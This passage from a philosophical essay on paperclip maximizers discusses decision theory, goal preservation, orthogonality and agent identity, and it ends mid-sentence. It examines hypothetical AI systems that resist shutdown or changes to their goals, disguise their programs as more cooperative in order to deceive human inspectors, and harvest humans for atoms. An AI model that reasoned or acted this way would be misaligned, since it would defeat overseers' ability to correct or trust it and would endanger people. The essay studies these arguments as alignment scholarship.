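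Parfit (1984) gives an example of this kind of disposition in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a reward, but he can't pay until he gets there. The man never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert. Similarly, a paperclip machine might need a tow to a factory where it could make 1,000,000 paperclips, and the driver might want 1,000 of them after they arrive. A machine that would hand them over ends up with 999,000, while one that would refuse gets no tow and makes none.

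Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. He excludes cases of incompetence, such as a thief who keeps getting caught because he misjudges when he can get away with stealing. The stranded man makes no such mistake, but his disposition still leaves him in the desert. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory that each person should aim for his own life to go as well as possible. Under that theory, the man should make himself trustworthy if he can, because his aim is to have a good life, not always to choose rationally. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer aims to get paperclips, not to choose as a paperclip maximizer would. If it can get more paperclips by becoming a machine that sometimes gives them away, it has a reason to become one.

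The philosopher David Gauthier goes further and concludes that the standard theory of rationality needs revision (Darwall, 2022). His reason is that in many situations, everyone ends up worse off than under some alternative if each person directly maximizes their own utility (Gauthier, 1992, *Morals by agreement*). He recommends becoming a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking one would be to their advantage. He argues that because having this disposition is in a person's interest, acting on it is rational.

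Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Suppose you and I live on a desert island, and neither of us can deceive the other. You try to enslave me by threatening to explode a bomb whenever I disobey. I make myself ignore all threats so that you will have no reason to make any. But in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that a disposition justifies an act only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had saved my life some time ago. By Gauthier's revised test, I should still refuse to give you the coconut and die.

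If Gauthier said instead that the disposition must be beneficial at the time of the act, he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Once the machine is at the factory, being trustworthy has already got it the tow. Unless it needs another agreement, it would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to cheat the driver.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition consists of. It might be a mechanism that forces the agent to cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. A machine with such a mechanism would still want only paperclips, but its payment to the driver would not be voluntary. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with similar agents. The machine would then pay willingly, and the payment would maximize its utility, but it would no longer want only paperclips. MacIntosh thinks these are the only possibilities,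 since an agent's behaviour either expresses its preferences at the time or does not.

He assumes, however, that we already know which action a preference for paperclips supports. Some writers on AI reject both evidential and causal decision theory in favour of logical decision theories. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an agent that follows one of these theories decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. Both the predictor's forecast and the machine's choice depend on that output, so the machine takes one box. The driver's forecast also depends on it, so the machine pays him. But the defect in the press doesn't, so the machine oils the press. The machine doesn't need to rewire itself or acquire a second preference to do any of this.

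| What the machine follows | Newcomb's boxes | The press | The driver, once at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | Takes one | Doesn't oil it | Doesn't pay |
| Causal decision theory | Takes both | Oils it | Doesn't pay |
| Logical decision theory | Takes one | Oils it | Pays |

All three machines have the same preferences. Whether the payment counts as a failure to maximize depends on what we compare it with. At the factory, the machine would have 1,000 more paperclips if it didn't pay. But the policy of paying yields 999,000 more than the policy of refusing. Arbital's definition applies to one action at a time, and on a causal reading the machine doesn't meet it when it pays. The machine does fit Yudkowsky's description in the podcast of a system that works out which policy leads to a very large number of paperclips. In the preference sense, it is a paperclip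 maximizer throughout, unless it had to acquire a new preference to pay.

Parfit's objection still applies when we compare policies. Suppose that a machine that gives in to threats would lose 1,000 paperclips to each of 100 threats, while a machine known to ignore threats receives only one, by accident, and loses 20,000 paperclips when its enemy carries it out. Ignoring threats is the better policy by 80,000 paperclips. But when the accidental threat arrives, the machine could save 19,000 paperclips by giving in. An advocate of comparing policies must say that the machine should lose those paperclips for the sake of threats it has already avoided.

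### Cooperating with a paperclip maximizer

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both testify. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that this story requires people to pretend they don't care about their partner at all, which he says they can't do. He replaces one of the prisoners with a paperclip maximizer from another universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance the machine can use to make paperclips. Humanity and the machine must work together to produce it, but each has one chance to defect by seizing an extra share, which destroys some of the supply. Leaving the extra share alone counts as cooperating.

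| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The humans and the machine meet only once. The machine cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't bribe or threaten it with paperclips in ours. Few readers would feel guilty about depriving it of two paperclips to save another billion people. Yudkowsky asks readers what they would do, and says in the comments that he never said he would defect.

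A causal machine defects, since this gains it one paperclip whatever the humans do. If the humans reason likewise, the result is a billion lives and one paperclip, although both sides would prefer two billion lives and two paperclips. For an evidential machine, let p be the probability that the humans cooperate if the machine does, and q the probability that they cooperate if it defects. It expects

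Cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

so it cooperates if p − q is greater than one half. Two copies of the same machine could easily meet this condition, since each would expect the other to choose as it did. It is less clear why humans and a paperclip maximizer would. They might if the humans could read the machine's program and cooperated only when they saw that it would cooperate too. A logical machine would then also cooperate, because the humans' choice would depend on the output of its algorithm.

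A machine that wants only paperclips may therefore cooperate, even in a single encounter with strangers. It cooperates because it expects more paperclips that way, not out of kindness or fairness. If the humans were certain to cooperate whatever it did, p and q would both be 1, and it would defect to get three paperclips instead of two. It would also take both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor always filled the opaque one.

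The humans would also have to understand the machine well enough to know what it would do. Parfit notes that the best disposition may be to seem trustworthy without being so, which is why he has to assume that the stranded man can't lie. A machine that could pass the humans' inspection and then seize the extra share would get three paperclips, so it has a reason to make its program look more cooperative than it is.

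Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues that a powerful paperclip maximizer would usually have a way to get more paperclips than it could by sparing humanity and trading with us, as people sometimes hope it would. Human workers could make some paperclips in exchange for their lives, for example, but the machine could make more by taking the workers apart and using their atoms to build better paperclip-making equipment.

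## Would a rational or very intelligent paperclip maximizer ever stop wanting paperclips?

A paperclip maximizer that can rewrite its own program to pass Newcomb's test could also rewrite it to want staples. The usual view is that it wouldn't, because a machine that wanted staples would make fewer paperclips. Some philosophers reply that a perfectly rational machine could drop its goal without making a mistake. Others think a sufficiently intelligent one would see that paperclips aren't worth wanting.

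### The argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any advanced AI system would try to protect its utility function from change. By a "drive" he meant a tendency or disposition, as *Instrumental succession* explains, and not a conscious urge. Bostrom made a similar argument in "The Superintelligent Will". For a paperclip maximizer, it goes like this:

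1. The machine ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain, including paperclips it would make long after today.
2. What it makes in the future depends on what it wants then.
3. It knows this, so it expects fewer paperclips if it starts to want staples than if it goes on wanting paperclips.
4. It takes the action from which it expects the most paperclips.
5. So it keeps its goal, and resists anyone who tries to change it.

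In a forum example, the machine chooses between a future with 10³⁰ paperclips and one with 10³². Suppose it expects the first if it changes its goal and the second if it doesn't. The second has a hundred times as many paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal. It may know that it would be perfectly satisfied as a staple maximizer, but it ranks futures by their number of paperclips, not by its satisfaction.

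*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the central step with a paperclip maximizer that is considering switching its goal to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping the paperclip goal will probably result in more.

Only steps 1 and 4 come from the definition of a paperclip maximizer. Steps 2 and 3 describe the machine's situation and can be false. If the machine is about to lose contact with its factory permanently, its later goals may not affect the number of paperclips. If it doesn't understand its own program, it might delete its goal while clearing out old files. And even if the argument is sound, engineers who are stronger than the machine could change its goal despite its resistance. Goal preservation is therefore a prediction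 about what a paperclip maximizer will do. If such a machine lost its goal, we would learn something about its situation or abilities, but there would be no contradiction.

The argument is easier to make for paperclips than for goals in general. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability of success, but some goals have no obvious measure of success. For a paperclip maximizer the measure is obvious, since one action promotes the goal better than another if the machine expects it to produce more paperclips.

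It also doesn't follow that the machine will go to great trouble to protect its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. A paperclip maximizer has to weigh costs too. Suppose a guard against tampering uses up C paperclips' worth of wire and reduces the chance of a change of goal by r. With the numbers from the forum example, the guard is worth building if

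r × (10³² − 10³⁰) > C

The difference between the two futures is 9.9 × 10³¹ paperclips, so the machine should be willing to give up 990 billion of them to remove a risk of one in 10²⁰. If a machine had only enough wire for 400 paperclips and faced a risk of one in a thousand, it would save 0.4 of a paperclip on average by removing it, so it shouldn't give up even one.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want their conclusions to hold for agents with almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal but fails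 to take a means that the goal requires.

Suppose a machine wants paperclips all Monday and bends every piece of wire it can find. On Monday night it deletes its goal, and on Tuesday it ignores a delivery of wire. By then it no longer has a goal that requires it to make paperclips, so Southan and colleagues argue that an agent like this never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. They claim only that rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, not that a rational agent will do so.

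Some philosophers give the requirement to take the means to one's ends wide scope, like the necessity in "Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried." Let W stand for "the machine wants paperclips", B for "it bends wire", and R for "rationality requires that". The two readings are

R(W → B) and W → R(B)

On the first, the machine can meet the requirement by bending wire or by ceasing to want paperclips. The second seems stricter, but it also requires nothing of the machine on Tuesday, when W is false.

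The obvious objection is that the mistake happens on Monday night. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows on Monday that unless she presses a certain button that day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. If she doesn't press it, she fails to do something necessary for a goal she still has.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will then fail at the goal only once it no longer has that goal.

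This reply puts too much weight on when the failure happens. An agent can choose bad means to its goal and still achieve it. A machine that wants paperclips and doesn't plug in its press has made a mistake, even if an engineer plugs it in a minute later. The failure can also come when nobody is left to have the goal. If a dying woman wants her children to inherit her house, tearing up her will is a bad way to get what she wants, even though she will be dead and want nothing by the time they lose the house. It is hard to see why deleting a goal should be different from dying in this respect.

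The timing problem doesn't affect a paperclip maximizer as we have defined it. On Monday night the machine can keep its goal or delete it, and it expects keeping the goal to produce more paperclips. If it deletes the goal, it hasn't chosen the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, so it violates the definition before the wire arrives.

That answer depends on a demanding definition of having a goal. Southan defines a goal more loosely, as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Marian can intend to paint a wall blue without ranking all possible futures by their blue walls, and if her intention covers only what she does while she has it, losing it may not conflict with it. So part of the dispute is about which kind of goal an AI system would have. A paperclip maximizer has the demanding kind by definition, but that doesn't settle whether a machine somebody actually builds would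 be a paperclip maximizer.

### Is keeping a goal part of having it?

Another reply is that Southan and colleagues describe something too weak to be a goal. If an employee told her boss that her goal was to finish a report, but that she didn't care whether she kept trying to finish it, the boss might wonder whether it was really her goal. Wanting something normally includes a tendency to make decisions that bring it about, and this tendency would work against a decision to stop wanting it. Gandhi, for example, would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to murder people.

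Southan answers that a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and that not every such goal has to work like Gandhi's. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to cover any likely superintelligence, including one unlike a human. Someone who gives up a goal may become less happy, which is a reason to keep it, but a machine without well-being wouldn't have that reason.

An agent can have a goal and later give it up. Bostrom notes that someone may decide to have a child while foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, which changes their final goals. That doesn't mean they never had their earlier goals. Similarly, a machine that gave up paperclips could once have wanted them. If keeping a goal were part of having it, this would be impossible, and goal preservation would be true by definition.

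A weaker version is more plausible. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim this evening only if I still feel like it then. If so, losing the desire in the afternoon is no loss to me, even by my current standards. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. If I want a friend to recover from an illness, I want her to recover even if I will have forgotten her by then.

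Southan and colleagues use the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday, and it is hard to see what she has lost. Her desire for cake is probably conditional, and Southan concedes that cake isn't the best case for the argument. A paperclip maximizer's desire is more like the wish for a friend's recovery. It is about how many paperclips will exist on Tuesday, whether or not anybody wants them then.

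A machine with this goal therefore cares now about paperclips at later times, including times when it may no longer care about them. But having the goal doesn't include keeping it. The machine has a reason to keep the goal only when, and only because, keeping it leads to more paperclips.

### Today's values and tomorrow's

The difference between the two kinds of desire is easier to see in symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and let V_t be the values that the machine has at that time, so that V_0 stands for its present values. It could try to maximize either of these:

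E[Σ V_0(s_t)] or E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

The first judges every future state by what the machine wants today. The second judges each state by what the machine will want when that state arrives. Suppose the machine can change its goal on Monday night and has three plans:

| Plan | Monday | Tuesday | Total by Monday's values | Total by each day's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on wanting paperclips | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
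| Want cakes from Tuesday | 10 paperclips | 30 cakes | 10 | 40 |
| Want sand from Tuesday | 10 paperclips | A beach with a billion grains | 10 | 1,000,000,010 |

A machine that uses Monday's values keeps its goal. One that uses each day's values decides to want sand, because there is already plenty of it. (The last column assumes that a grain of sand is worth as much to a machine that wants sand as a paperclip is to one that wants paperclips. Utility has no natural unit, so a designer would have to choose how to compare them.)

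Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) that an agent of the second kind, which they call hedonistic, will modify itself to have a goal that is as easy as possible to satisfy. An agent is safe from such changes if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a modification would affect its later behaviour. If it doesn't foresee this, it may give up its goal by accident.

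The hedonistic machine was never a paperclip maximizer in the preference sense, so it doesn't show that one would stop wanting paperclips. It ranked futures by how well they would satisfy whatever it wanted at the time. On Monday that led it to make paperclips, much as another machine made them because it wanted a high number on a counter.

The timing problem doesn't assume this kind of machine either. Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping a goal leaves the agent with no unfulfilled goal, not that it satisfies anything. Roughly, they count failures against the goals an agent has when it fails, so each of the three plans has zero failures. An agent that only avoids failures in this sense therefore has no reason to prefer any of the plans, whereas the hedonistic machine has a positive reason to want sand.

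A very short-sighted machine could also change its goal. If it counts only Monday's paperclips, all three plans score 10 and it may pick any of them. But planning two steps ahead usually gives it a reason to keep its goal.

Even a far-sighted machine doesn't need to keep exactly the same goal. Suppose it wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it could save a little memory by deleting the part about killing. If killing someone would never help it make more paperclips from then on, the shorter goal would lead to the same actions, so the machine would lose nothing by the change. The argument for goal preservation gives the machine a reason to protect what its later goals will make it do, and keeping its current goal is usually, but not always, the best way to do that.

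### What Gallow proves about random desires

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about agents in general, not only those that want paperclips. Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we don't know. He represents her desires by a function D that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. He then assumes that chance picks this function in a way that meets three conditions:

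- We expect her to value every world equally.
- For any world, she is as likely to value it by some amount above that average as by the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values others.

He also assumes that she is ideally rational, and so takes the action with the highest expected utility by her present desires.

In his example, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires, after which she will certainly choose a. She is as likely to prefer a as b. If she cares only about the prizes, she never has a reason to change her desires. If she prefers a, she gets it either way and is indifferent. If she prefers b, she needs to keep her desires to get it.

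The result is less obvious if she may also care about the change itself. She then has to compare three worlds. In two of them she keeps her desires and gets a or b, and in the third she changes her desires and gets a. She will keep her desires if she values either of the first two worlds more than the third. On Gallow's assumptions, the chance that she values "keep, a" above "change, a" is one half. She will also keep her desires if she values only "keep, b" above "change, a", so the chance that she keeps them is more than one half. If the three values come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, and she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. With ten prizes to choose from, the probability would be 10/11.

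Gallow doesn't claim that Sia is more likely to keep her desires in every decision where she could change them, though some of his other results do hold for every decision of a given type. He expects the same mechanism to work in many other cases, but he has no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. He also gives a case in which keeping her desires would defeat them. Sia wants only to push the left-hand button as often as possible, but pushing it makes her want only to push the right-hand one, and pushing that makes her want to push the left-hand one again. If she refused to change her desires, she could never push the left-hand button. A paperclip maximizer would be in a similar position if the only lever that made a paperclip also made the machine want staples. It would pull the lever because that would get it one paperclip instead of none.

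The assumption of random desires doesn't fit a machine that we know is a paperclip maximizer. If we learn how much it values one world with a thousand paperclips, we know how much it values every other world with a thousand. It cares whether its desires change only if the change would affect the number of paperclips. In the choice between prizes, it would therefore behave like the version of Sia who cares only about the prizes, and would never prefer to change its desires.

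Gallow's result also can't resolve the timing problem, because it assumes that Sia compares the three worlds by her current desires, even the world in which she will have lost them. That is a reasonable assumption about a rational agent, but Southan and colleagues dispute it.

### Giving up the goal to get more paperclips

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which step 3 of the standard argument fails. An AI of roughly human intelligence cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. It realizes its interests clash with those of its programmers, who will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but once it no longer feared being turned off, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers would probably see this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want.

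The calculation is the same one that usually favours keeping the goal. Suppose the machine would make 10³² paperclips if it survived with its present goal, but has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving. If it changes its goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and will make half as many. It expects

Keep the goal: 0.01 × 10³² = 10³⁰

Change the goal: 0.9 × (5 × 10³¹) = 4.5 × 10³¹

so changing its goal produces 45 times as many paperclips on average.

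Omohundro had already listed three situations in which an agent would want to change its utility function: when it has preferences about the function itself, when storing the function uses a lot of resources, and when the change would improve how others treat it. In the third case, for example, an agent might add a desire to take revenge even when that would leave it worse off, and show this to its enemies to deter them from attacking.

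According to Miller and colleagues, most goal changes will meet three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. The last condition matters because the machine would otherwise do even better by pretending to change. In the story, it makes its program easier to read so that the programmers can check that the change is real.

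By the time the machine can turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its own program for a hidden device that its earlier self might have installed to restore the old goal, because it now regards becoming a paperclip maximizer again as a disaster.

On the day it rewrites its goal, this machine is a paperclip maximizer in the preference sense, and rewriting the goal is what that definition requires of it. Afterwards it would sacrifice some paperclips for its programmers, so it no longer fits that definition. But if all goes well, it may bring about more paperclips than it could have by any other plan, and so maximize them in the achievement sense. This is the reverse of the machine that gambled and lost, which wanted the most paperclips but didn't get them.

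Whether a paperclip maximizer has to change its goal to keep a promise to its programmers depends on its decision theory. If it follows a logical decision theory and the programmers can read its algorithm, it might keep the promise without acquiring a new preference. Miller and colleagues note that decision theory probably matters for their examples, but they leave it aside.

One change can also lead to another that the original machine would have hated. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By the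 shared goal, the outcomes are worth

War: ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

Giving in: ½ × 0 + ½ × 300 = 150

so both machines give in. The former paperclip maximizer has made two reasonable decisions, and now it wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its first ally might then have trusted it less.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in any environment. The cases count against this version because whether the machine changes its goal depends partly on how intelligent it is. Miller and colleagues accept the weaker version, that each combination is possible in some environment, and they think even the strong version holds for a machine far more powerful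 than everything around it. In their cases, the machine gives up its goal because others have power over it. Its intelligence helps it see that it should do so, without leading it to conclude that paperclips are worthless.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suggest that a very intelligent paperclip maximizer might stop wanting paperclips. In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2021), they distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends, from general intelligence, which humans have and which includes the ability to reflect on those ends. The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, while the second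 is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. Proponents of the argument assume that it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. A machine that couldn't consider this would lack an ability that ordinary people have, so it would be odd to call it superintelligent. They still think a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

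Häggström, who co-wrote the story about the programmers, replied in a 2021 paper. He argues that the machine may well be able to consider whether other things matter more than its goal, but that doing so doesn't have to change what it wants. A paperclip maximizer could read all of moral philosophy and write an excellent essay concluding that people matter more than paperclips. If it still ranks actions by how many paperclips it expects from them, the essay will affect what the machine does next only if it also affects the number of paperclips, for example by persuading a steel company to trust the machine.

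Both sides rely on a definition of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean only instrumental skill, so it is unsurprising that more intelligence, in his sense, doesn't by itself give an agent new goals. But the definition doesn't show that engineers could produce this skill without also producing a tendency to revise goals. The two often go together in humans, though other kinds of minds may differ.

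Müller and Cannon's definition of intelligence adds the ability to reflect on goals. To show that a superintelligent machine would give up paperclips, they also need to show that reflection would change what the machine wants. If they made that change part of the meaning of "intelligence", a machine that went on wanting only paperclips would, by definition, not be superintelligent. It could still be better than we are at physics, strategy and engineering, and just as dangerous.

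In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI might change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, and that a fully autonomous agent would be one that could decide for itself what its goal should be. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* replies that there is no widely agreed way for a utility maximizer to derive a new final utility function. Such a machine may still be possible, but a program that only searches for the action with the highest expected number of paperclips won't gain the ability to choose a new goal merely by searching better. Somebody would have to add that ability, or training would have to produce it.

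The same paper notes that many AI researchers don't think of goals as quantities to maximize. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of the world that the system either achieves or doesn't, such as having "enough paper clips". A machine with that goal could stop pursuing paperclips once it had enough, but its goal wouldn't have changed, and it would never have been a paperclip maximizer.

### Would a superintelligence reason its way to ethics?

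Petersen argues in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) that reasoning about its goals could lead a machine to ethics. Human-friendly goals seem too complex for programmers to write down in advance, so a superintelligence with such goals would have to learn them. He argues that learning what one's final goals are amounts to reasoning about them. A superintelligence would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so reasoning about its own goals could lead it to take others' goals into account.

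A machine that is still learning what it wants has to take seriously the conclusions it will reach later, even though it doesn't share them yet. It therefore already treats some goals it doesn't have now as relevant. If nothing important distinguishes its own later goals from somebody else's, it seems arbitrary to consider only its own.

But the conclusion applies only to a machine that has to learn complex final goals, and even then Petersen says only that its reasoning could be ethical. A paperclip maximizer's goal is much simpler. The maximizer may have to interpret that goal, for example to decide whether a bent wire that can't hold paper counts as a paperclip, but it can do so without asking whether it should want paperclips. A machine that ranks futures by paperclips could also agree that the line between agents is blurred and still see no reason to promote any agent's goals for their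 own sake, including its own future goals. It protects its future goal because it wants paperclips.

Leonard Dung assesses arguments of this kind in "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (2024). One holds that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other, so a superintelligence would have to be good at both. Dung replies that this misreads the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence is independent of goals, not of other abilities. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what is right and still not have the goal of doing it.

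Another argument combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action to be right is to some extent motivated to do it. According to this argument, a superintelligence would discover the moral facts and therefore be motivated to act on them. Dung thinks the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

The difficulty resembles the one about hemlock and Socrates. If being motivated is part of making a moral judgment, we can't first establish that the machine has made one and then infer that it will be motivated. Suppose it can predict exactly which actions people would call wrong, and explain why, but has no inclination to avoid them. An internalist should say that it hasn't made a moral judgment, but saying so doesn't change the machine's abilities or goals. To conclude that it would stop wanting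 paperclips, the internalist would have to show that anything intelligent enough must make moral judgments in this motivating sense, and the definition of a moral judgment can't show that. Even then, a weak motive to do right might lose to a strong desire for paperclips.

Dung adds that the current state of AI research gives further reasons to think a superintelligence could have bad goals. The CoinRun program is a modest example of how ability can develop without the intended goal, since it became skilled at the game without acquiring the goal of getting the coin.

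## If an agent's goal changes, is it still the same agent?

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips on Monday and only staples from Tuesday onwards. Engineers rewrote its goal overnight and changed nothing else, so we can set aside whether the change was rational. On Tuesday it has the same arms, the same memories of bending wire and the same knowledge of where to find iron ore, but it uses them to make staples.

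On the one-agent description, a single agent used to want paperclips and now wants staples. It has stopped being a paperclip maximizer, just as someone who grows up stops being a child. On the two-agent description, the agent that wanted paperclips no longer exists, and a different agent now runs on the same hardware.

These descriptions match on what the machine does each day but differ on whether Tuesday's agent is a former paperclip maximizer. Under the two-agent description, Tuesday's agent never wanted paperclips, so it isn't a paperclip maximizer even in the history sense.

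### Kinds that a thing can leave

Philosophers call terms such as "horse" and "car" sortals because they say what kind of thing something is. A phase sortal typically applies to a thing for only part of its existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colt, which still exists after it matures and stops being a colt. A persistence sortal applies to a thing for as long as it exists. If somebody crushes a car into a metal cube, the car is gone. But if somebody converts the car into a boat, it is unclear whether one thing was first a car and then a boat. The encyclopedia notes that uncontroversial examples of persistence sortals are hard to find.

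Let K(x, t) mean that x belongs to kind K at time t, and E(x, t) that x exists at t. A kind is permanent if

□∀x∀t∀t′((K(x, t) ∧ E(x, t′)) → K(x, t′))

or, in words, if nothing could belong to it at one time and exist at another time without belonging to it. Otherwise the kind is temporary.

The definition of a paperclip maximizer specifies what something has to do on Monday to be a paperclip maximizer on Monday, and the machine can meet that condition on either description. The definition leaves open whether a paperclip maximizer can later become something else. Concluding that it can't would put the "must" in the wrong place again.

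On the two-agent description, the hardware survives the night and the agent doesn't, so they must be two different things, even though on Monday they were in the same place and made of the same atoms. Philosophers have the same puzzle about a clay statue, since squashing it seems to destroy the statue but not the clay. Many of them accept that the statue and the clay are two things, so this odd consequence doesn't refute the two-agent description.

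Partial changes are a bigger problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Substance* discusses a sword-stick, which is both a sword and a walking stick. The philosopher David Wiggins held that when the sword-stick can no longer work as a sword, it ceases to exist and a walking stick replaces it. The encyclopedia calls this ad hoc. It would be at least as strange to say that a machine that wanted both paperclips and staples ceased to exist when it lost interest in staples.

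The engineers could also change the goal slowly, moving 1 per cent of the weight from paperclips to staples every night for 100 nights. If any change of preference ends an agent, they would end 100 agents. If a change this small never ends an agent, then each day's agent is the same as the next day's. Identity is transitive, so the agent that wants only staples at the end is the same one that wanted only paperclips at the start. The machine would change no more on the night when staples first outweighed paperclips than on any other night, which counts against saying that it became a different agent then.

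The claim that the machine is the same agent on both days needs support too. Having preferences and acting on them on both days shows that there is always an agent present, but not that it is the same one. A country can have a king on both Monday and Tuesday even though one king died in between. The machine also differs from a person who changes careers, because that person still wants most of what they wanted before, whereas the machine wanted only one thing and no longer wants it.

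### Is an agent its preferences?

An advocate of the two-agent description might say that an agent simply is its preferences, so new preferences make a new agent. This implies that

x and y are the same agent if and only if x and y have the same preferences.

Suppose that two machines, Left and Right, stand in different factories and both rank futures by how many paperclips exist in the universe. Somebody could switch Left off while Right kept running. If Left and Right were a single thing, whatever was true of one would be true of the other, so they are two things despite having the same preferences. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have a high degree of qualitative identity, like two poodles, but not numerical identity, which holds only between a thing and itself.

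This refutes only half of the claim. An agent might still be unable to survive losing its preferences. Similarly, Socrates perhaps couldn't survive ceasing to be human, though being human isn't what makes him Socrates instead of Plato. The example of Left and Right shows that we can't identify an agent by its preferences alone, but not that Monday's agent survived the night. This is compatible with the preference-based definition, which requires only that preferences determine what kind of agent something is.

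Someone could reply that Left and Right are two machines but one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* describes a view on which x and y can be the same F without being the same G. For example, one person who takes two flights may count as two passengers. Left and Right would certainly cooperate well. If Right could get more paperclips out of a coil of wire, Left would want Right to have it.

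But if Left thinks a crate is empty and Right thinks it is full, this one agent believes both. A paperclip maximizer built by aliens in a distant galaxy would also be part of the same agent. We could avoid this by requiring the machines to share information or to run copies of one original program, but then being the same agent takes more than having the same preferences.

If each machine's goal refers to the machine that has it, the two machines can have different preferences, but those preferences can't be what makes them separate agents. Suppose each machine's goal is "that I make paperclips", and a delivery of wire would let Left make 1,000 or Right make 1,200. Left wants the wire to go to Left, and Right wants it to go to Right, so we can count two agents by counting two sets of preferences. However, we know what Left prefers only because we already know that "I" in Left's program refers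 to Left. If we compare only the words, the two goals are the same. An ordinary paperclip maximizer doesn't have a goal like this anyway, because it doesn't care who makes the paperclips.

### Would the machine rather keep its body or its goal?

In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom argues that keeping one's final goals is in a sense "even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental aim. He thinks the opposite seems true of humans because survival is usually one of our final goals. A software agent that can easily switch bodies or copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular piece of hardware.

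Suppose the engineers offer our machine three plans on Monday night:

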